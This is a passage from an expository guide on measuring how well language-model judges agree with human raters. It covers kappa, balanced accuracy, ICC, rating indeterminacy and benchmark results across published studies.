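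Real datasets rarely have the same amount of noise in every item. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) therefore estimates the noise in each item's average from the spread of its ratings, then subtracts the mean of these estimates from the total variance of the averages. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each. In one application, a program that predicts how people rate the quality of speech recordings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 overall and 0.39 on recordings with bursts of distortion. The ceilings for these correlations were 0.95 and 0.70, so noisier human ratings explain part of the drop but not most of it.

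Cumlin tested the method by splitting raters into two halves and checking whether the squared ceiling from one half predicted that half's correlation with the other. The predictions were accurate in three of four datasets and somewhat too low in the fourth (0.26 against 0.30). But both halves came from the same pool of people. SummEval's crowd-workers would pass a test like this, since their ceiling for relevance is 0.907, higher than the experts', yet the judge's correlation with them is 0.073.

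A panel can have a high ceiling and still measure the wrong thing, because t is only what similar raters agree on. A mistake that all of them share is part of t, so adding raters raises the ceiling without removing the mistake, just as repeated weighing never removed the bathroom scale's extra 3 kg. When raters confer, one expert can persuade the other two to accept a mistake, which then counts as agreement instead of noise. The SummEval experts' ceiling may therefore be higher than it would have been if the three had worked alone.

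### Items with more than one defensible rating

The formulas above treat every difference between raters as noise, but one person can read "You people are unbelievable" as an insult and another as a compliment without either making a mistake. The post lacks context, and the instructions may not specify whether a mild insult counts as toxic. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term "rating indeterminacy" for items like this, where even a single rater may consider several answers reasonable. Asking raters to look again helps to separate such disagreement from error, because a rater who misread the post will withdraw the answer, while one who took it as an insult can defend it.

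Most rating tasks make raters choose one answer, which hides whether they would also have accepted another. Suppose 20% of raters would accept only "yes, toxic", 50% would accept only "no", and 30% consider both defensible. If the last group splits evenly when forced to choose, 35% of all raters answer yes and 65% answer no. If raters may instead tick every answer they find reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call giving a response set, 50% tick yes and 80% tick no.

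The forced answers would be the same if 35% accepted only yes, 65% accepted only no and nobody accepted both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can't be recovered from forced choices unless the task tells raters what to do when both answers fit, for example by choosing a "maybe" option.

This can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. Suppose one judge's response sets match the people's exactly, but it always answers yes when both answers fit. It would answer yes 50% of the time and look biased next to the human rate of 35%. Another judge that never ticks both answers, and answers yes 35% of the time, would look perfect. If a website's policy is to hide every post that at least half of its raters could reasonably regard as toxic, the judge that looked biased would correctly hide this post, and the one that looked perfect would leave it up.

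In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that selecting a judge by forced-choice agreement could give a result up to 31% worse than selecting it by response sets. Nobody had collected human response sets for these tasks, so the researchers reconstructed them from forced choices. They tried a range of assumptions about how people settle unclear cases, but assumed that people settle them the same way for every item in a task. The 31% is therefore an estimate of how large the problem could be rather than its usual size.

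Researchers who already have forced-choice ratings don't need to collect all their ratings again. In the same experiments, collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items was enough to estimate how to convert one into the other, and this worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. However, response sets require more work from raters, and the method doesn't cover continuous scales.

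### How contested items can flatter a judge

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) show in *Beyond correlation* that human disagreement can also make a judge look better than it is. One of their datasets was MNLI, in which five people decided whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, labelled each pair 20 times, and the researchers compared its most common label with the people's labels. The table gives chance-corrected agreement for one half of the dataset; results for the other half are almost the same.

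| Sentence pairs | Share of pairs | Among people | Judge's majority with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

When all five people chose the same label, the judge chose a different one 11% of the time. The judge looks as good as a person in the top row because of the contested pairs, where people agree so little that almost anything compares well with them. In the extreme case, two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, so their agreement is zero and a coin toss is certain to match one of them.

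The second row is a little unfair to the judge, though, because human agreement is 1.00 only as a result of selecting pairs on which people agreed. A sixth person wouldn't have matched the other five every time. The lower rows favour the judge, because comparing a majority of 20 labels with a majority of five involves less noise than comparing two individuals. A fairer benchmark would be an extra person whose labels weren't used to sort the pairs. The 11% still deserves attention, since unclear wording doesn't easily explain errors on sentences that five people understood in the same way.

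A single coefficient can also hide other problems. On SummEval's coherence scale, Mistral Large 2 never gave a 1 and rarely gave a 5, although the experts' median score was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. Elangovan and colleagues recommend plotting the two sets of ratings and reporting agreement separately for items on which human raters agree and items on which they don't.

Separate reporting requires keeping the individual ratings. Narayanan found that one release of SummEval contains only averages. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 include only the three most similar of up to five ratings for each item, which makes the raters look more reliable than they were.

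### Asking judges which panel is right

Two panels of human raters sometimes reach opposite conclusions. Huidrom and Belz (2025) used language models to decide between them in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, a paper for the GEM workshop on evaluating generated text. They took three human evaluations that had each been repeated by two other teams, where one repetition agreed with the original and the other didn't. They gave the raters' tasks to groups of three or four models and correlated the average scores that each evaluation gave to the competing systems.

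| What people rated | Systems compared | Models with original | Models with dissenting repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3 | 0.84 to 0.99 | −0.66 to 0.01 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 7 | 0.89 to 0.97 | −0.15 to 0.06 |
| Coherence of basketball reports | 5 | 0.96 to 0.98 | −0.63 to −0.55 |
| Grammaticality of basketball reports | 5 | 0.70 to 0.83 | 0.13 to 0.36 |

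The basketball reports were also rated on avoiding repetition, and the results were much like those for coherence. Huidrom and Belz conclude that the repeat studies that disagreed are probably the unreliable ones. They consider the method safe when varied models agree strongly with one another and with one side, and disagree strongly with the other. They also suggest that models may reflect the opinion of the whole population better than a few raters can, because they have learned from so much text.

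It would be circular to trust judges because they agree with people and then trust those people because they agree with the judges. Huidrom and Belz partly avoid this, because the models could have disagreed with both sides. But the models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The nine groups that rated the meeting summaries were combinations of only six models, so their ratings were bound to be similar. With three systems, unrelated scores would also correlate at 0.84 or more about 18% of the time.

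One of the seven "systems" in the meeting study is a set of summaries written by people, which nearly everyone rated far above the rest. Without them, the published scores give correlations of only 0.21 to 0.57 between the models and the original study, while the repetition that agreed with the original still reaches 0.88. The models' scores mostly confirm that the human summaries were best, and are much weaker evidence of how the six programs compare. The dissenting panel didn't put the human summaries first, which is a fair reason to doubt that panel.

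Huidrom and Belz suspect that coding errors caused the dissent. A correlation near zero might mean that scores were attached to the wrong texts, and a negative one that someone reversed a sign. SummEval's crowd ratings may also have been attached to the wrong texts. If someone had mixed up the summaries within each article, the crowd-workers would still agree with one another. Their ratings would still vary with the article but not with the program that wrote the summary, and their correlation with the experts' ratings would be close to zero. Narayanan found all four of these patterns. There is no direct evidence of a mix-up, but none of Narayanan's controls rules it out.

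A reversed sign doesn't explain the basketball ratings well. It would have put the human-written reports last, but the dissenting panel ranked them third of five for coherence. That panel ranked reports built from a fixed template first, whereas the original raters had ranked them last. The template reports list one player's statistics after another, and some readers may find that easy to follow. If so, using the models' ratings to overrule the panel would dismiss a legitimate opinion.

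When model judges disagree with a panel of human raters, researchers have good reason to check the panel's records and code. If they instead drop that panel and cite the judges' agreement with the remaining one as evidence of validity, the argument is circular, because they kept the remaining panel for agreeing with the judges. They would need ratings from new people who had no part in the choice.

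## Choosing and calculating a measure of agreement

Once people and a judge have rated the same items, a researcher must summarize how well their ratings match. Many measures can do this, but they can give very different values for the same ratings because they measure different things. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, advises choosing one to suit the type of data and the number of raters.

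| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How often do the two give exactly the same label? | Percentage agreement |
| How much more often than their label frequencies alone would produce? | Cohen's kappa |
| How close are their scores, if a near miss counts as less than a big one? | Weighted kappa |
| How close are several raters' ratings, if some of them skipped items? | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Could one rater's score replace another's as a number? | Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) |
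| Do the judge's scores rise and fall in a straight line with the people's? | Pearson correlation |
| Do the two put the items in the same order? | Spearman or Kendall correlation |
| What share of the positive items does the judge find, and what share of the negative ones does it leave alone? | Sensitivity and specificity |
| How well does the judge separate positive from negative items, however common each is? | Balanced accuracy |

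### Two samples with 90% agreement

Suppose people and a language model both judge whether each of 1,000 answers is acceptable. People accept 900 answers in a lopsided sample and 500 in a balanced one.

| Sample | Both accept | Only people accept | Only the judge accepts | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 860 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Balanced | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |

People and judge agree on 900 of the 1,000 answers in both samples. But in the lopsided sample, a judge that accepted everything without reading it would also reach 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

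κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels kept their frequencies but were independent. In the lopsided sample, people accept 90% of the answers and the judge accepts 92%, so by chance they would both accept 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.828 of the answers and both reject 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008. That makes p_e 0.836, and κ = (0.900 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.39. In the balanced sample, p_e is 0.5 and κ = 0.4/0.5 = 0.80. The judge that accepts everything would get a κ of 0, which means its agreement with people is no better than chance.

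Sensitivity and specificity show where the judge fails in the lopsided sample. If we take the people's labels as correct and "acceptable" as the positive label, its sensitivity is 860/900 = 0.96 and its specificity is 40/100 = 0.40. It accepts 60 of the 100 answers that people rejected, so someone using it to study what makes answers unacceptable would lose most of the relevant cases. People accepted half of the 80 answers that it rejects. In the balanced sample, both figures are 0.90.

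Published results show similar gaps between raw agreement and kappa. For example, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports raw agreement of about 0.85 but a kappa of about 0.5 for the best judges on MT-Bench. The gap is partly due to the raw figure leaving out items that people called ties.

### What label frequencies do to kappa

The judge from the lopsided sample has low specificity, but this explains only half of the difference between 0.39 and 0.80. The judge from the balanced sample is right 90% of the time about both kinds of answer. If it rated the lopsided sample, it would still agree with people 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.59. The fall from 0.80 to 0.59 therefore comes entirely from the label frequencies, and the remaining fall to 0.39 comes from the first judge's low specificity.

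Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, gives a formula for a simple case. Two raters are each right with probability q, whatever the true label, and p is the share of items that are truly positive:

κ = p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + p(1 − p)]

Two raters who are each right 95% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, agree on 90.5% of items however common the positive label is. Their kappa changes a great deal:

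| Truly positive items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.905 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.905 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.905 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 0.905 | 0.14 |

This problem arose when two vets examined the eyes of 60 dogs to decide which were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 of the 60 left eyes, or 88%, but their kappa was only 0.18. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) rearranged the data so that the vets still agreed on 53 eyes but said yes and no about equally often, and kappa rose to 0.77.

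Some statisticians therefore prefer measures that treat chance differently. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is 2p_o − 1 for two labels, which gives 0.80 for both of our samples. Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa but sets the expected agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of positive labels. In the lopsided sample π is 0.91, so the expected agreement is only 0.164 and AC1 is 0.88. In the balanced sample AC1 is 0.80.

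AC1 thus ranks the lopsided judge above the balanced one, even though the lopsided judge misses 60% of the answers that people rejected. The choice of measure can matter as much in real data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), human raters answered yes to one question in 11.8% of cases, and the same answers gave a kappa of 0.41 and an AC1 of 0.85. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compared four systems that read American companies' annual filings. When a change in the rule about which documents counted made positive labels more common, kappa rose and AC1 fell for all six pairs of systems.

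*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reports that one group of statisticians recommends AC1 for small, lopsided samples because it varies less from sample to sample, while another stresses that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity being estimated. Neither coefficient shows which label has low agreement. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for each label. If a is the number of items that both raters call positive, d the number that both call negative, and b and c the numbers of each kind of disagreement, agreement is 2a/(2a + b + c) for the positive label and 2d/(2d + b + c) for the negative label. The vets' agreement was 94% for yes and 22% for no. In our lopsided sample, it is 95% for accepting and 44% for rejecting.

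### The case for balanced accuracy

Researchers often use a judge to compare groups, for example to find out which of two chatbots breaks a safety rule more often. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that kappa, accuracy and F1 are all poor guides to choosing a judge for this purpose. If a chatbot breaks the rule in a share x of its answers, the judge will report the share

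y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

The first term counts the violations that the judge catches and the second counts its false alarms. If we subtract one chatbot's y from the other's, the constant part cancels:

difference reported = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The expression in brackets is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, equals (J + 1)/2, so it always ranks judges in the same order as J. The judge in our lopsided sample has a J of 0.36 and a balanced accuracy of 0.68. If the error rates stayed the same, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 3.6 points with this judge and 8 points with the judge in the balanced sample.

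Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 answers, of which 8.3% break a rule. Judge A has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and judge B has 0.57 and 0.92. B has the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), F1 and kappa (0.42 against 0.38). But A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49), so it preserves more of any true difference.

They also simulated 100,000 cases in which a researcher has to pick one of three judges to rank five chatbots. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked them best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. (The main text and the appendix give different sample sizes for this simulation.)

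The argument leaves out noise. J determines how large a difference the judge will report on average, but a larger difference isn't easier to detect if the reported rates also vary more by chance. Another of Collot and colleagues' own examples shows this:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Specificity | 0.975 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Reported rates when the true rates are 10% and 20% | 4.75% and 7% | 2% and 4% |
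| Answers needed from each chatbot | About 840 | About 560 |

The last row shows how many answers are needed for the expected difference to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, but B needs a third fewer answers because it raises no false alarms. When violations are rare, even a low rate of false alarms adds a lot of noise, because most answers could trigger one.

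Collot and colleagues also acknowledge that balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, which may not suit a safety team that has to catch nearly every violation. They add that the formula assumes the judge makes errors at the same rate for every chatbot, so it fails if the judge favours answers from models related to itself.

They reject kappa because it measures consistency between two raters, which they consider irrelevant when the truth is known. That is reasonable for a yes-or-no question with a checkable answer. For clarity or offensiveness, the reference labels are people's opinions, but balanced accuracy still counts every disagreement as the judge's mistake. Balanced accuracy also depends on whose labels we treat as correct. In the lopsided sample, it is 0.68 for the judge against the people and 0.72 for the people against the judge, while kappa is 0.39 in both directions.

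### Why "0.6 is good" misleads

Many papers call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial" agreement. The label comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, in which Landis and Koch (1977) divided the scale into steps of 0.2, from "slight" to "almost perfect". They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and introduced the labels to discuss one example, in which two neurologists had diagnosed patients with suspected multiple sclerosis.

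On that scale, the two raters in the table above, who are each right 95% of the time, have "almost perfect" agreement if half of the items are positive and "slight" agreement if 99% are. Whether a judge meets a fixed threshold therefore depends partly on the sample. A researcher could get a judge over the threshold by adding more items with the rare label, without improving the judge.

A single number also hides its uncertainty. Bland gives an approximate standard error for kappa:

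SE = √[p_o(1 − p_o)/n] / (1 − p_e)

The standard error for the lopsided sample is 0.058, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.28 to 0.50, which includes both "fair" and "moderate" agreement. The vets' interval for left eyes ran from −0.02 to 0.38.

A better benchmark is the same measure calculated for pairs of people rating the same items. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used this benchmark for 54 judges. Of these, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings, but only 27 of the 36 also had a kappa similar to the one between human raters, which averaged 0.80. Even with this benchmark, as Bland points out, how much agreement is enough depends on what the ratings are for. More disagreement is acceptable in a study designed to detect a large difference than in one designed to detect a small difference.

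### When every score is one point too low

Scores on a scale raise a further question, because a judge can be wrong by a little or a lot. Suppose a panel gives five explanations the scores 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The judge is always exactly one point too low. The same ten numbers produce these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.25 |
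| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.65 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.68 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.72 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations | 1.00 |

Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha have the same basic form:

1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

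For linear weights, the disagreement on an item is the distance between the two scores, and for quadratic weights it is the square of that distance. Every distance here is 1, so the observed disagreement is 1 in both cases. If we pair each of the panel's scores with each of the judge's, the average distance is 1.4 and the average squared distance is 3.08, which gives 1 − 1/1.4 = 0.29 and 1 − 1/3.08 = 0.68. Alpha pools all the ratings to calculate the chance level instead of keeping each rater's separate, so it can handle any number of raters and missing ratings.

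The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the differences between items with all the variation in the scores. For n items and k raters, the version for a single rater and absolute agreement is

ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / [MS_I + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E)]

The three mean squares come from an analysis of variance. MS_I reflects how much the items' averages differ, MS_R how much the raters' averages differ, and MS_E the remaining variation. In the example they are 2.6, 2.5 and 0, so the ICC is 2.6 / (2.6 + 0 + 0.4 × 2.5) = 0.72. The consistency version drops the last term of the denominator, so it doesn't penalize a constant offset. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) point out in *Intraclass correlation* that a consistency ICC higher than the absolute one indicates a systematic difference between raters. The ICC has ten forms, and Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting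 and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, ask researchers to state which one they used.

Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Adding a constant to every score changes neither the covariance nor the standard deviations, so the correlation stays the same. Compressing the judge's scores evenly into half the scale also leaves the correlation unchanged, although it halves every difference between texts. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks. Kendall's correlation, when there are no ties, is the proportion of item pairs that both raters put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders.

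Whether the missing point matters depends on the theory. If the theory only compares texts, such as those with and without examples, the missing point cancels out, like the bathroom scale's extra 3 kg. But if the theory says that most textbook explanations score below 3, the judge's scores could confirm it just because they are too low. The error also matters if people rated one group of texts and the judge rated the other, because it would then look like a difference between the groups.

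In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge's scores on one criterion had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the average of 16 experts, but the judge's mean score was 3.50 on a five-point scale and the experts' was 4.59. Reporting only the correlation would hide this gap of more than a point.

### How the grading scale changes agreement

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether people and models agree better on some scales than on others. Twelve graduate students (six women and six men) and six models from different companies, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six tasks, 25 from each, and raters could use fractions on every scale. The students rated the same items on different scales in separate sessions, about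 a week or more apart.

The researchers then calculated the absolute-agreement ICC between each item's average score from people and its average score from the models. The last column below gives the average distance between these two scores as a share of the 0–5 scale's length.

| Task | ICC, 0–5 | ICC, 0–10 | ICC, 0–100 | Average distance, 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 | 11.1% |
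| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 | 10.2% |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 9.5% |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 13.0% |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 | 10.0% |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 | 8.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that people and models agree best on the 0–5 scale, which came first overall and in four of the six tasks. The evidence is modest. They give no confidence intervals, and a rough calculation for 150 items puts the interval around 0.853 at about 0.80 to 0.89, which includes the results for the other two scales. The same raters scored the same items each time, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than that. But for chatbot answers, with only 25 items, the interval around 0.517 runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.75, so the 0–10 scale's advantage on that task could easily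 be chance. Li and colleagues also tried four temperature settings with two of the models, and 0–5 was best or joint best in six of the eight combinations.

The weaker results on the 0–10 scale may be due more to the human raters than to the models. Among the six men, the reliability of the average rating fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, and their agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751. The women's reliability hardly changed, and their agreement with the models fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. A few men who rated less carefully in one set of sessions could have caused much of the overall drop.

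Each model's scores also varied with the scale used. After rescaling all scores to run from 0 to 1, the researchers found that the average ICC between a model's scores on the three scales was 0.96 for moral choices but 0.74 for chatbot answers. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so some of this variation is probably random. Still, the differences are a good reason not to compare scores from studies that used different scales.

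The differences between tasks are much larger than those between scales. People and models were closest together on chatbot answers, at 8.5% of the scale, yet that task has the lowest ICC. On toxicity they were further apart, at 13.0%, but the ICC is 0.862. The ICC compares errors with the spread of the items, and the chatbot answers probably all got fairly similar scores while the toxicity scores ranged widely. A narrow spread can lower the ICC considerably. For the five explanations from earlier, it would have been 0.375 instead of 0.72 if the panel had scored them 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 and the judge had again been exactly one point too low.

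Mixing tasks can raise the ICC in the same way, by adding between-task differences that are easy to agree on. Under Koo and Li's rule of thumb, values from 0.75 to 0.9 are "good". The overall figure of 0.853 falls in that range, but "good" would be a poor description of the models' ratings of summaries, truthfulness or chatbot answers.

### Agreement on items and agreement on rankings

A language model judge can be nearly useless for assessing single texts and still correctly rank the systems that wrote them. Suppose three programs each write 100 summaries, and people and the judge decide which ones are acceptable. The judge may disagree with people about many of the summaries but still rank the programs in the same order by how many acceptable summaries each wrote.

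| Program | People accept | Judge accepts | Both accept | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 36 | 52 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 16 | 52 |

The judge and the people both rank the programs A, B, C, so the Kendall correlation between their rankings is 1. But they give the same verdict on only 154 of the 300 summaries, and kappa is 0.03. Within each program's summaries, the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the people's. The judge may detect each program's style and accept that style at about the right rate. Such a judge could help someone choose a program, but it couldn't help to test a theory about what makes a summary good, because its verdicts don't indicate which of A's summaries are good.

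*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measures both kinds of agreement on the same data. It uses 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a request to two anonymous chatbots and choose the better answer. Five judges compared the same pairs of answers, and Han and Kim ranked the nine chatbots by each judge's verdicts and by the human votes. Nine chatbots form 36 pairs, and the Kendall correlation shows how many of these pairs a judge ordered differently from the voters.

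| Judge | Kappa, single votes | Kendall correlation, rankings | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 of 36 |

The kappas are low partly because of the study's design. Han and Kim left out votes that ended in a tie, but recorded a tie for the judge whenever swapping the order of the answers changed its choice. Depending on the judge, 12% to 22% of verdicts were ties, which couldn't match any vote. Each vote also came from a single user, whose taste may have been unusual. The two top-ranked judges are small, cheap models. Their verdicts are close to the voters' preferences, but this doesn't show that they judge better than Opus.

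Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim predicted that rankings would agree closely despite low agreement on single votes, with a median Kendall correlation above 0.8. The median was 0.67. Whether averaging helps depends on the kind of error. For 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human preference, Han and Kim calculated how many verdicts each judge needed to reproduce that preference reliably. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 for 22 of the pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more for eight of them. Where these two judges shared the voters' preference, their verdicts were less noisy than individual human votes. Luna failed on 16 of the 23 pairs at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. It strongly favoured Anthropic's chatbots compared with the voters, and collecting more verdicts doesn't remove this preference.

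Other studies have found the same limit. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and machine ratings of how chatbots behave. For single replies, the correlations between the two ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the ratings for each of the 25 chatbots raised agreement substantially overall, but agreement on deference remained poor.

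A language model judge can reverse the order in which people rank systems. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) tested search programs that sort documents by relevance to a query. People rated some of the reference rankings above every program built on a language model, but the language model judges rated all of those programs above the same reference rankings.

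## How far machine judges agree with people, task by task

A judge that agrees closely with people on one task may hardly agree with them on another. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* using JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already rated. They had 11 language models rate the same items, and for most datasets they gave the models the human raters' own instructions.

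### Twenty datasets in 2024

The table shows some results for the six models that nearly always gave a usable answer. The last column shows how well a single human rater agreed with the group's combined rating, where Bavaresco and colleagues could calculate it.

| What people judged | Measure | GPT-4o | Range of the six models | One person with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows an instruction | Kappa | 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.84 | – |
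| The same, with deceptive wrong answers | Kappa | 0.58 | 0.06 to 0.58 | – |
| Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.13 to 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.32 to 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Quality of news summaries | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.36 to 0.59 | 0.62 |
| English–German translations, 2020 | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.20 to 0.63 | 0.81 |
| English–German translations, 2023 | Spearman | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.23 | – |
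| Chatbot replies (two properties) | Kappa | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | −0.24 to −0.09 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o did about as well as a single human rater on factual consistency and news summaries. It did better on recipes, even though the human rater had the advantage of being compared with a group rating that included their own. On chatbot replies, no model did much better than chance. People agreed with one another fairly well on that task, so human disagreement can't explain the models' poor results.

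The safety results are harder to interpret because models often refused to judge sensitive texts, and the researchers replaced these refusals with random verdicts. Random verdicts pull kappa towards zero but not below it, so the negative values mean that models and people disagreed systematically.

Agreement on translations was much lower for the 2023 texts than for the 2020 texts, and Chinese–English translations showed the same drop. Translation programs may have improved so much that their outputs were closer in quality and harder to rank, which would lower the correlation even for an equally good judge. These judges all date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to how well current models rate translations.

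Bavaresco and colleagues also found that all the models correlated better with non-experts than with experts, and agreed with people more on human-written texts than on machine-written ones. Both comparisons are between different datasets, so these differences may come from the tasks rather than from who rated or wrote the texts. In SummEval, however, where experts and crowd-workers rated the same summaries, Narayanan found that the judge correlated with the experts but hardly at all with the crowd-workers.

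### What newer models changed

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine companies, released between April 2024 and March 2026, and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They used three sets of paired answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons and records which answer people preferred. JudgeBench (unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH) has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, many of them about mathematics or programming. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. The table gives kappa for some of the judges, with each one's rank among the 21 in brackets.

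| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 0.451 (9) | 0.487 (14) | 0.809 (14) |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
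| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Range of all 21 | 0.376 to 0.511 | 0.271 to 0.875 | 0.616 to 0.898 |

Across three OpenAI models spanning two years, kappa nearly doubled on JudgeBench, from 0.309 to 0.606, but barely changed on MT-Bench, from 0.451 to 0.457. The newer models were much better at recognising a correct answer but hardly any better at predicting which answer people would prefer. A researcher who wants a judge for clarity or persuasiveness therefore can't assume that a more capable model will agree with people more.

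The rankings also changed from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 15 places lower on JudgeBench (the paper's abstract gives 14). Norman and colleagues conclude that a ranking on one benchmark doesn't carry over to another. However, Llama's exact rank on MT-Bench meant little. Its kappa of 0.465, based on 2,391 comparisons, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.44 to 0.49, which includes the scores of the judges ranked 2nd to 14th. Comparisons between judges are somewhat more precise than this because they all rated the same pairs, but the scores are still too close for exact ranks to matter.

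Norman and colleagues also repeated the test several times with 17 of the judges. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most repeatable, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992 between runs on MT-Bench. It was also the most biased towards one position. When the researchers showed it every pair in both orders, it picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time, although each position held the better answer equally often. Gemini 2.5 Flash also combined high repeatability (0.988) with strong position bias (about 63%). Repetition alone can't reveal this kind of error.

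The study found almost no preference for longer answers. The correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. That is suspiciously low, and the measure may need checking. Chen and colleagues showed that surface features such as length predict about two-thirds of the human votes on MT-Bench, so the verdicts of a judge that agrees with those votes should correlate with length even if the judge has no bias.

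Several of the models can reason at length before they answer. Norman and colleagues switched this off or restricted it to make the comparison fair, so the results may underestimate how well those models judge in normal use.

### Why 85% agreement came with a kappa of 0.48

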